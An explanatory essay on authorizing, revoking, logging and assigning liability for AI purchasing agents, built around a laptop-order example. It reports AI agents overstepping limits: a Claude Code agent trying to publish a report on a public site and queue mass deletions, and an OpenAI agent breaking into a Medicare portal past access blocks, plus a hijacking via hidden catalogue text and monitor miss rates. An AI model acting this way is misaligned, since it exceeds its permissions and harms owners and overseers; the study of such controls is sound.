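A supplier can't predict what an employee will do either. A password doesn't show whether its owner is careless, dishonest or about to resign. People also copy one another's rule-breaking, and Vaid based the predictions about agents on research into human conformity.

In some ways, an agent is easier to judge than an employee. A company can test it on 3,000 practice orders in an afternoon, far more than an employee would tolerate, and it has no personal debts that would give it a reason to embezzle. Companies already check people's actions through spending limits and second signatures, and the method described above applies the same kind of check more often.

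The fear of losing a job discourages some fraud by employees, but there is little reason to think the prospect of retraining or replacement restrains an agent in the same way. Such sanctions matter most when somebody is tempted to break a rule knowingly, because they do much less to prevent honest mistakes.

Speed makes both kinds of failure worse, because an agent can repeat a bad order at several suppliers before anyone opens the first confirmation email.

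The biggest difference is probably that copies of an agent can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose 200 employees each have a 1% chance of misreading a certain kind of instruction on a given day. On average, two will get it wrong each day, and if their mistakes are independent, the chance that ten or more do is below one in 10,000. Now suppose 200 copies of an agent share a flaw that is triggered in all of them on 1% of days. The average is still two failures a day, but about one day in 100 has 200 failures and the rest have none. If each copy places 30 orders that day, that could mean 6,000 bad orders.

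Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes, because the copies have read different things. Employees aren't fully independent either, since a badly written memo can mislead a whole department. But a supplier that has had no trouble with 199 copies has learned less about the risk of a shared failure than it would have from 199 people, so it makes sense to limit what all the copies can spend together, even if each one has a good record.

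## Keeping the check current at machine speed

A supplier may have good reason to trust an agent at 9:00 but not at 9:20. In between, the employee may have cancelled the order, the company may have withdrawn the agent's permission, or the agent may have read something that changed its plans. How quickly the supplier needs to find out depends on how much the agent can do in the meantime.

### Why one login isn't enough

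A single check at login works well for a person who orders a few things and leaves. An employee who acts every 30 seconds takes 20 actions in a ten-minute session. The employee's job and spending limit are unlikely to change in that time, and the employee would probably know if they did.

An agent's job can last much longer. South gives the example of an agent that sets up a new employee by ordering hardware, creating an HR record and enrolling the person in benefits over days or weeks. In that time, the manager who started the job may move to another team, and the agent may begin using tools and data that nobody mentioned at the start. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this "authorization decay", in which initially valid permission becomes outdated, excessive or unclear as the work goes on. An expiry time solves only part of the problem, because a token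 can outlast the job or expire halfway through it.

Scripts also run for years, and some make calls as fast as any agent. But if the company withdraws the toner script's permission an hour late, the script will only check toner levels and perhaps order a few cartridges in that time. The same delay is more dangerous with an agent because nobody knows what it will do in that hour. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, its programming agent. When an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and an automated check stopped it. A script would have reported an error unless an engineer had programmed it to try the public site.

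An attacker who steals a script's key isn't limited by the script's code, so cutting off access late can be as harmful for a script as for an agent. But the attacker has to steal the key first, while an agent can start acting differently with the key it already has.

### How much an agent can do before access ends

The company can estimate its exposure with a simple formula:

```
actions before cut-off = actions per second × seconds until access ends
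```

The table compares an employee who acts every 30 seconds with an agent that makes 10 calls a second.

| How access ends | Employee's actions | Agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| The token expires in an hour | 120 | 36,000 |
| The token expires in five minutes | 10 | 3,000 |
| A revocation takes effect in 10 seconds | 1 at most | 100 |
| The credential has 50 uses left | 50 | 50 |

These are worst cases. On average, a five-minute token will have about two and a half minutes left when the company revokes it, enough time for 1,500 calls.

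The remedies also work only once somebody decides to cut the agent off. If a malicious page hijacks the agent and nobody notices for 20 minutes, the agent can make 12,000 calls in that time. A 50-use credential doesn't prevent this, because the server would renew it 240 times.

Ten calls a second is fast for a single agent that waits for its model before each call. In Prakash's delegation test, described earlier, the model's calls took about 2.7 seconds per task. An agent that makes one call every three seconds makes 1,200 an hour, still ten times as many as the employee. It can go much faster by writing a short program to make the calls or by dividing the work among sub-agents.

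The number of calls is also a poor measure of harm. Most of the 36,000 might be catalogue searches, while a single operation can be very destructive. In another case Anthropic reports, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of containers) and had queued deletions that would have interrupted training jobs on hundreds of chips.

Few companies publish how fast their agents act or how long a revocation takes to reach every service, so most of the available numbers are assumptions or simulations. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, simulated a sales agent that makes 100 calls in each time step. After revocation, it made:

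- 6,000 calls when its token had 60 steps left
- 2,400 when it rechecked its permission every 23 steps
- 500 when the server pushed out the revocation, which took five steps to arrive
- 50 when its credential had a 50-use limit

These results had to match the formula exactly, because the simulated agent never changed speed. In a second, more informative simulation, ten slower banking agents made about 15 unauthorized calls on average with pushed revocation, 30 with expiry, 32 with use limits and 35 with periodic checks. Use limits therefore help most with fast agents, and for slow ones they may be no better than a token that is about to expire.

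SPIRE's signed tokens last five minutes by default, but *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) finds that none of the three protocols it compares enforces an expiry time, and that tokens sometimes stay valid for hours. An agent making 10 calls a second could make 144,000 calls with a four-hour token.

### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy for the supplier is a shorter token, because it already checks expiry times. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests a lifetime of about five minutes, after which the agent has to request a new token and the server can refuse. An agent working an eight-hour day would need 96 tokens, and it would have to stop if the server were down for more than five minutes. It also needs something to renew the token with, such as a refresh token, and a thief would then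 try to steal that instead. (Proof of possession makes the stolen copy harder to use.)

The supplier could also check the token with the authorization server on every call, so that a revocation takes effect at the next one. With 200 agents each making 10 calls a second, that means 2,000 queries a second, and every call has to wait for an answer. If the server fails, the supplier must either refuse all the calls or accept them unchecked. Saving each answer for 30 seconds would reduce the load but let a revoked agent make up to 300 more calls. A better compromise is to check the token's status for every order but not for catalogue searches.

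A use limit adds less overhead than checking every call. Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, calculates that a 50-use credential adds one renewal for every 50 calls, or 2%, and a ten-use credential adds 10%. But an agent making 10 calls a second uses up a 50-use credential in five seconds, so 200 such agents would request 40 new credentials a second.

As with a shared budget, somebody has to count the uses. Two suppliers that count separately would each allow 50 uses, and 200 hijacked copies with a credential each could make 10,000 calls. Parakhin also points out that an attacker could choose the 50 most damaging actions. For an order worth thousands of dollars, a limit of one use is more sensible than 50.

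Risk-based re-approval lets ordinary requests through and requires a person to approve unusual ones. South suggests sending the approval requests to another device through CIBA, the approval method described earlier. Risk-based re-approval works for clear warning signs, such as a new delivery address, but less well for subtle ones, because agents lack the consistent habits that anomaly detection relies on. The agent may also have to wait until morning if an approval request arrives overnight.

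### Pushing out the news

With pushed security events, the company tells the supplier when something changes, so the supplier doesn't have to keep asking. Tulshibagwale (2023), in *Shared Signals Framework*, describes a standard way to send such messages. A companion standard defines what the messages can report: Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, or CAEP for short. Suppose the company discovers at 9:16 that someone has hijacked its purchasing agent. The process would look roughly like this:

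1. The company's identity provider and the supplier have already set up a connection and agreed which events to share.
2. The company ends the agent's session.
3. The identity provider creates a "session revoked" message, which identifies the session and can include the time it ended and the reason.
4. It sends the message to the supplier, or holds it until the supplier next asks for new messages.
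5. The supplier checks that the message is genuine, finds the matching session and stops accepting requests from it.

Other CAEP messages report that a credential has changed, that a detail in a token is out of date, or that the risk from a user or device has moved between low, medium and high. The supplier can respond to these without cutting the agent off completely, for example by allowing searches but not orders.

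CAEP covers "human or robotic users", but it wasn't designed around agents. Its list of credential types includes passwords, certificates and hardware keys but not API keys, although two companies can agree to add other types. One of its sample messages also shows a possible delay, with the session ending 168 seconds before the identity provider creates the message. The times are only illustrative, but an agent making 10 calls a second could make 1,680 calls in that time.

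The final specifications appeared in September 2025, after more than six years of work by tens of companies, according to Tulshibagwale (2025). The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum requirements for products that exchange messages about revoked sessions, changed credentials and devices that no longer meet security rules. A product doesn't have to support all three kinds of message, so the company has to find out which ones its supplier will act on.

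Step 1 is the main weakness for the laptop order. The company can set up a connection with its usual supplier, but the agent found the second supplier only that morning. Short-lived tokens and use limits work better with the second supplier because they don't depend on the company reaching it in time.

### Revocation down a chain of sub-agents

Cancelling the purchasing agent's token may not stop its sub-agents. In the three-step chain described earlier, the ordering sub-agent's token was valid until 10:15. Suppose the company withdraws the employee's grant at 9:50, but the second supplier checks only signatures and expiry times. The sub-agent can keep using its token for another 25 minutes, long enough to make 15,000 calls at 10 a second. The company may not know this token exists, because the sourcing sub-agent created it without contacting a server.

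South called revocation down such a chain "largely unsolved" in October 2025. Scope attenuation doesn't help much, because it limits what each sub-agent may do but includes no signal that the original grant has ended.

Token exchange should make revocation easier, since a server issues every token and can keep a record of them. However, cancelling one token doesn't automatically cancel the tokens made from it. Jones and colleagues also allow the server to issue a refresh token with the new token, so software can continue after the original credential stops working. This is useful for a job that runs overnight, but it could let a sub-agent keep its access after the grant behind it ends.

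*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* also suggests that the supplier could look up every token in the chain, including the parents. This catches a withdrawn parent but gives up the main advantage of offline tokens.

Another solution is never to give sub-agents the real credentials. Otsuka and colleagues describe a vault that holds the credentials and gives each agent only a reference to them. The agent sends the reference to the vault, which can make the call on its behalf, and the company can stop the agent by cancelling the reference. Every call has to pass through the vault, so the company must keep it running and secure.

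Revocation can also go too far. Suppose the IT and finance departments share one sourcing agent, and IT withdraws its permission. The agent should stop work for IT but continue for finance. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system called VERA that lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent source of authority remains valid. But the agent must not use finance's permission to complete IT's unfinished orders, so the company has to record which permission each order relies on.

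### Stopping work that has already started

Even revoking every token may leave work in progress. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines what a company can conclude from common signs that an agent has stopped.

| Sign | What it establishes | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| A service acknowledges a request to cancel | The service accepted the request or tried to cancel | Work already in a queue or with a sub-agent |
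| The agent's process exits | That process has stopped | Jobs it started on other machines |
| The server revokes a token | That token no longer works | Tokens made from it, and orders already accepted |

For example, the purchasing agent might reserve 15 laptops at 9:14 and queue a message to confirm the order at 9:20. At 9:16 the company cancels the task, revokes the token and shuts down the agent. The message is still in the queue, so the supplier's software may confirm the order at 9:20 without checking the token again.

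In Zhu and Wang's solution, the company records that the old grant has ended, so that nobody can create new permissions from it. Each service that could complete an action then puts up a "fence", which rejects anything that still depends on the old grant. The system also has to account for messages in transit, because a message can be travelling between two services while both their queues are empty. The system reports that the work has stopped, that it hasn't, or that its status is unknown, and it never treats a timeout as proof that the work has stopped.

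In the tests, a scheduled action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that ended the grant without a fence. Ending the grant and putting up a fence blocked it in two other runs. The tests didn't involve real outside providers, and the method depends on each service agreeing to put up a fence. A laptop supplier might do this for a large customer, but probably not for a new one.

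Zhou and Zhang explain that what revocation can still prevent depends on how far the agent's work has gone. Revocation can stop an agent from opening a price list, but if the agent has already read the list, the company would also have to delete the agent's context and any saved notes. The company can't recall a price that the agent has already sent to another supplier.

An order whose outcome is unknown is harder to handle. Many services recognise a repeated order by its identifier and ignore the duplicate, which works when a script resends the same request. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may change its plan after a timeout. It might split the order in two, and the supplier wouldn't recognise either half as a repeat. The company should therefore find out what happened to the original order before it lets any agent try again.

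### Removing an agent's identity

Revoking an agent's access doesn't remove its identity. The agent may still have an account, a place on the supplier's list of approved buyers and permission to request new tokens. The company will want to keep these if it has only paused the agent to investigate a strange delivery address. But if it has retired the agent, or an attacker has taken control of the agent's identity, leaving them in place gives someone a way to regain access.

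Companies already have a standard for managing employees' accounts across many services, called SCIM. According to South, a proposed extension would let them manage agents in the same way. To remove the purchasing agent, the company would:

1. Delete the agent's identity from its central system and invalidate all its credentials.
2. Notify every service that recognises the agent.
3. Have those services remove the agent from their access lists.
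4. Transfer or close anything the agent owns, such as saved orders and scheduled jobs.

Deletion doesn't replace revocation, because a supplier that checks tokens offline may accept an old one until it expires. The company should also avoid reusing the deleted agent's name, or a new agent might inherit permissions that somebody forgot to remove.

An employee usually leaves a company once, on a date HR knows. A company may create and retire hundreds of agents in a day, so it needs a rule that ends each agent's identity when its task ends. NIST notes that organisations often use short-lived agents without realising that the agents' credentials and permissions should be short-lived too.

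### How well people review requests

Asking a person to approve an agent's actions helps only if the person reads the request. Some of the best evidence on this comes from Claude Code, which used to ask users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and by August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%.

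Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A more revealing experiment, commissioned by Anthropic, had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request at some point in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

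The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with its classifier. But even if real users caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss more than half. We don't know whether purchasing staff would do better, although a delivery address is probably easier to judge than a line of code.

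Many people avoid permission requests. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had switched to a mode without them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off.

NIST compares the problem to an attack in which a criminal who has someone's password sends login requests to that person's phone until they accept one. A busy agent can wear its user down the same way without any attacker.

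### Approving a plan or budget once

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests. But a user may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, and the experiment didn't test whether people notice a dangerous plan.

Zhou and Zhang recommend the sequence suggested earlier for the laptops, in which the agent can only search until the employee approves a plan. One approval can then cover every call that carries out the plan, as long as its conditions still hold. For the laptop order, it might look like this:

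```
buy:         25 laptops from the usual supplier
             15 laptops from the second supplier
spend:       no more than $60,000 in total
deliver to:  head office
ask again:   if a price rises by more than 5%
             if a supplier or address changes
             if the order isn't complete by 17:00
```

The employee decides once, and ordinary software can enforce all these limits however fast the agent works. The "ask again" lines matter because an approval can go out of date, just as a token can. Without those lines, the approval could become a broad "remember my approval" grant, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* links to people tiring of repeated requests.

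A classifier can review the steps that a plan doesn't cover. Claude Code's version receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages it has read, so neither can lead it to approve an action. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, usually because it wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorize an agent to overwrite a project's history.

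Sub-agents need an extra check because instructions from the parent agent look to them like instructions from the user. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when an agent hands over work, while the classifier can still compare the task with the user's request.

Claude Code goes back to asking a person after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. An agent making 10 calls a second would reach 20 blocked actions through false alarms alone in about eight minutes, so a company with faster agents would need a different threshold.

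Human review is still useful when people save it for the decisions that need it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them occasionally, but reviews each step when the work affects other teams. A purchasing manager could let the nightly restocking run within a budget and review only new suppliers and new delivery addresses. If two of these changes come up a week, the manager has time to phone the supplier before approving each one.

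## Recording who did what and who answers for it

Some bad orders will get through even when people review an agent's requests carefully, and someone will have to work out what happened. Suppose the 15 laptops from the second supplier never arrive. The supplier can show that it delivered them, but to a warehouse that nobody at the company recognises, and the company refuses to pay the $23,400.

### What a log needs to hold

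To trace the order, an investigator would want seven facts about it.

| Fact | In this order | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Employee 4471 | Whose authority the agent used |
| Agent instance | Ordering sub-agent 12-b | Which copy to stop |
| Grant | Up to $23,400, until 10:15 | Whether the agent had permission |
| Parent agent | Sourcing sub-agent 12-a | Who passed on the task |
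| Input relied on | A catalogue page read at 9:14 | Why the agent chose the warehouse |
| Action | 15 laptops to Unit 9, Dock Road | What the company needs to reverse |
| Result | Accepted as order 88213 | Whether the order took effect |

The toner script needs only a much shorter log because it has no parent agent, its permission rarely changes, and an engineer can tell from the code why it ordered a cartridge. If an employee had placed the order, a manager could ask why. An agent will also answer that question, but its answer is newly generated text and may not match what led to the choice.

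The input that caused the agent's action is the hardest fact to record. By 9:20 the agent may have read 50 web pages, and a list of them doesn't show which one influenced its choice. If the company saved the pages, it can run the agent again, perhaps 20 times with the suspicious page and 20 times without it. If the agent picks the warehouse in 18 of the 20 runs with the page and in none without it, the page is almost certainly the cause. Saving only the page's address isn't enough, because an attacker can change the page later.

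Storage is a fairly small problem. If agents place 6,000 orders a day and read 50 100-kilobyte pages per order, the company has to save about 30 gigabytes a day. But the log will contain price agreements and anything else the agents have read, which makes it worth stealing. It should identify each token without including a usable copy, so that anyone who steals the log doesn't also get working tokens.

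### The same order in two logs

If the agent used the employee's login, the supplier's record might look like this:

```
time:       09:20:07
account:    employee 4471
action:     15 laptops, $23,400, to Unit 9, Dock Road
result:     accepted, order 88213
```

With a delegation token, the supplier could record more:

```
time:       09:20:07
principal:  employee 4471
actor:      ordering sub-agent 12-b
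parent:     sourcing sub-agent 12-a
grant:      laptop orders up to $23,400, expires 10:15
action:     15 laptops, $23,400, to Unit 9, Dock Road
result:     accepted, order 88213
```

Neither record includes the catalogue page, because the supplier doesn't know what the agent read. Only the company, or whoever runs the agent for it, can log that.

| Question | Impersonation record | Delegation record | Delegation record and the company's log |
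|---|---|---|---|
| Did an agent place the order? | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Which copy should the company stop? | Unknown | 12-b | 12-b |
| Was the order within the grant? | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Why did the laptops go to the warehouse? | Unknown | Unknown | Probably the catalogue page |
| Did the employee want this order? | Unknown | Unknown | Only the original instruction can help |

If the impersonation record wrongly shows the employee as responsible, the company could use its own log to clear them, but the supplier might reasonably suspect that the company had edited the log.

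### Making changes to a log visible

A tamper-evident log is one that people can't alter without leaving signs. The usual method links the records with hashes:

1. The software calculates a hash of the first record.
2. It hashes each later record together with the hash before it: hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ).
3. Every hour, it sends the latest hash to an outside party, such as an auditor.
4. An investigator recalculates all the hashes and compares them with the auditor's copies.

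If an administrator changes the address in record 3, every hash from the third onwards changes. Without the auditor's copies, the administrator could recalculate them all undetected. Someone who alters a record before the next hourly hash goes to the auditor can still escape detection, so a company worried about hijacked agents might send hashes every minute.

The company may not want to show the supplier all 6,000 orders to prove that one record is genuine. It can instead arrange the hashes in a tree, in which each hash covers the two below it. It can then prove that the record belongs to the log with at most 13 other hashes. Public logs of website certificates use these trees.

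The hashes protect a false record as well as a true one. For example, the agent's software could log the head office address while sending the order to the warehouse. The gateway that sends the order should therefore write the record, and the agent shouldn't be able to write to the log.

### What a signature proves

Security engineers use the term non-repudiation for evidence so strong that a signer can't credibly deny having signed. The supplier may think it has such evidence, because the order carries a valid signature. But to get from the signature to the employee's wishes, it has to make several assumptions:

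- Someone used the agent's private key. The signature proves this.
- The agent's own software used the key. This is true if nobody had stolen it.
- The agent was working on the employee's task. This is true if nobody had hijacked the agent.
- The employee wanted this purchase. This is true if the agent understood the task correctly.

A digital signature can show mathematically which key signed an order, but not whether anyone intended the purchase. When an employee signs a paper order, the same person has usually read it and decided to approve it, so the signature is decent evidence of intent. An agent can sign thousands of orders that no person has seen. The employee's signature on the agent's mandate helps, but it covers the limits on what the agent may buy, not the particular purchase.

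In the warehouse dispute, the supplier can prove that the order matched a valid grant, and the company can also prove that its agent had read a page with a hidden instruction.

### Joining records across organisations

The evidence for this order could be in five places. The company's identity server has the grant, the agent's operator has the pages the agent read, the model provider knows which version answered, the supplier has the order, and the payment company has the payment. Each may use a different name for the same agent.

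The company could create a random number for the task and include it in the signed token, so that everyone logs the same number. A sub-agent could drop or replace a number kept outside the token. Clocks also have to agree. If the supplier's clock is 40 seconds fast and the agent makes 10 calls a second, an investigator who relies on the times alone could put about 400 calls in the wrong order. The supplier may also refuse to share its records, especially if they might show it was at fault.

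The IETF has started to discuss the problem. According to Flanagan, its 127th meeting, in San Francisco, included a "birds of a feather" session on Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT). The IETF typically holds such sessions to find out whether enough people agree on a problem to begin work on it, so a standard is probably some way off. Until then, companies can agree on identifiers and retention periods by contract, which is practical with a regular supplier but much less so with one the agent has just found.

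### The breach of a Medicare data portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) explains that OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine, not to break into anything.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of documents tabled in parliament. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Early on June 19, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body. It then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare statistics portal.

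The agent didn't log in. OpenAI told the agency by email that a weakness in the portal's public reporting page let the model run commands on the server "without a private account or password". The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. A summary in AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* adds that the agent reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks.

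It is less clear what the agent saw inside. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that nobody believed it had accessed personal information "at this stage". OpenAI said in its email that it had no evidence the agent had accessed credentials, but the headline of iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* contradicts this.

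By OpenAI's account, the agent didn't need credentials, so checking them more strictly would not have stopped it. If the agent had signed its requests, Services Australia might have been able to trace them to OpenAI from its own logs, but only if somebody had noticed them first. OpenAI instead identified the agent from its own records, in a review that covered billions of past training and evaluation runs.

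| Stage | Dates | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds and documents the breach | June 19 to August 12 at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | By September 10 | At least 29 days |
| The prime minister's office hears about it | By September 19 | 9 days |

OpenAI's email went to an address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff saw it the next afternoon, during a daily inbox check, and took until September 15 to confirm the weakness. Services Australia's page for such tip-offs, *Report a cyber security system risk*, tells readers not to use it to report cyber-attacks. If OpenAI used the address on that page, its email went to an inbox where staff expected reports of possible weaknesses, not of a break-in.

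Albanese made the breach public on September 24 and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Kwon accepted that telling officials directly would have been more appropriate, and said that OpenAI now reports such incidents immediately (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

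Other incidents also came to light slowly. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI took months to discover or disclose two more that it rated as critical.

### Why a person or organisation has to answer

An agent has no legal standing and can't pay for missing laptops or defend itself in court, so responsibility has to fall on a person or an organisation. In the Medicare case, there is little doubt that OpenAI is responsible, because it built the agent, ran it and gave it the task. In the laptop order, responsibility could fall on the employee who wrote the instruction, the company, the agent's vendor, the model provider, or even the supplier, whose catalogue contained the hidden text.

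The law of agency has long dealt with people who exceed their instructions. Suppose a human purchasing officer with a $60,000 limit orders $70,000 of laptops. Under the general rules in the United States, the company has to honour the order in any of these situations:

- **Actual authority.** The officer reasonably believed, from what the company had said or done, that it wanted the purchase. A clear $60,000 limit rules this out.
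- **Apparent authority.** The company's own words or conduct led the supplier to believe, reasonably, that the officer could place the order. A job title may be enough.
- **Ratification.** The company learns what happened and accepts the purchase anyway, for example by keeping the laptops.

If none of these applies, the supplier can usually claim against the officer personally.

AI agents don't fit these rules neatly. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, not as an agent in the legal sense. There is also no equivalent of a claim against the officer, because software has no money to pay it.

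A court might still borrow the idea of apparent authority, and the type of credential would then matter a lot. If the supplier received a delegation token with a $60,000 limit, it could hardly claim it believed the agent was authorized to spend $70,000. If the agent used the employee's login and the limit appeared only in its prompt, the supplier would have had no way to know about it, and the company would probably have to pay.

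The company can't get out of the contract merely because no employee saw the order. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which programs can form a contract even if nobody reviews its terms. Blaming the software is also unlikely to work. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But that was a small claim about bad information, and it doesn't settle who pays when an attacker hijacks an agent.

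### Where the law is unsettled

Courts sometimes have to establish what a party knew or intended, and it isn't obvious whose knowledge or intent counts when software made the choice. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on an exchange. The Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether the seller had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake. Because the program was deterministic, the majority looked at what its programmer knew. That approach would work for the toner script. But no programmer decided that the purchasing agent would use a second supplier, so a court would have to consider something else, perhaps what the company knew about the agent's weaknesses.

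Newer rules leave gaps too. The European Union's revised product liability rules, due to apply from December 9, 2026, treat software as a product. They compensate individuals for harm such as injury or damaged property, so they wouldn't help a company that paid for the wrong laptops. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

Criminal liability is harder to establish. Australia's offence of unauthorized access to restricted data applies only if a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorized. If the researchers only asked for spending figures, a prosecutor might struggle to prove either. However, Australian law can also hold a company at fault if its culture tolerated the conduct. Albanese said the government would take advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the police.

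The government also plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Carly Kind, Australia's privacy commissioner, is less sure that a lack of rules is the main problem. White quotes her concern that AI companies calling for regulation "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already".

### What a traceable agent reveals about its user

Flanagan thinks liability may be the most compelling reason to identify agents, but objects that identifying them can expose what their users are trying to achieve. A record of visits to several airline websites reveals fairly little. A full log of an agent's search for a flight could also include what the user told it, such as their budget, a medical condition and a job interview they are hiding from their employer. Services could learn even more by linking their records, as described earlier.

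This objection matters less for the laptop order, since a company's purchases are rarely intimate. It is serious for a personal agent, because the grant and the inputs are very useful to an investigator but are also the most revealing parts of the log.

Selective disclosure is a partial answer. It lets a person prove some facts from a signed credential while hiding the rest:

1. The issuer combines each fact with its own random number and calculates a hash.
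2. It signs the list of hashes and gives the traveller's agent the list, the facts and the random numbers.
3. The agent shows the airline the signed list, along with only the facts the airline needs, such as the spending limit, and their random numbers.
4. The airline hashes those facts and checks that the results are on the list.

The random numbers stop the airline from guessing a hidden fact by hashing likely answers, such as the names of common medical conditions. In a later dispute, the traveller can reveal more of the facts, and the airline can check them against the same list.

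However, two airlines that receive the same signed list can tell it comes from the same traveller, so the issuer has to provide a fresh one for each service. The airline also has to know about the medical condition to accommodate it. Selective disclosure doesn't cover the agent operator's own log, which still contains the whole instruction. Deleting that log after 30 days would protect the traveller, but OpenAI may have needed up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach. An operator could encrypt the log, keep it for longer, and give the key to an independent party that would release it only for an investigation.
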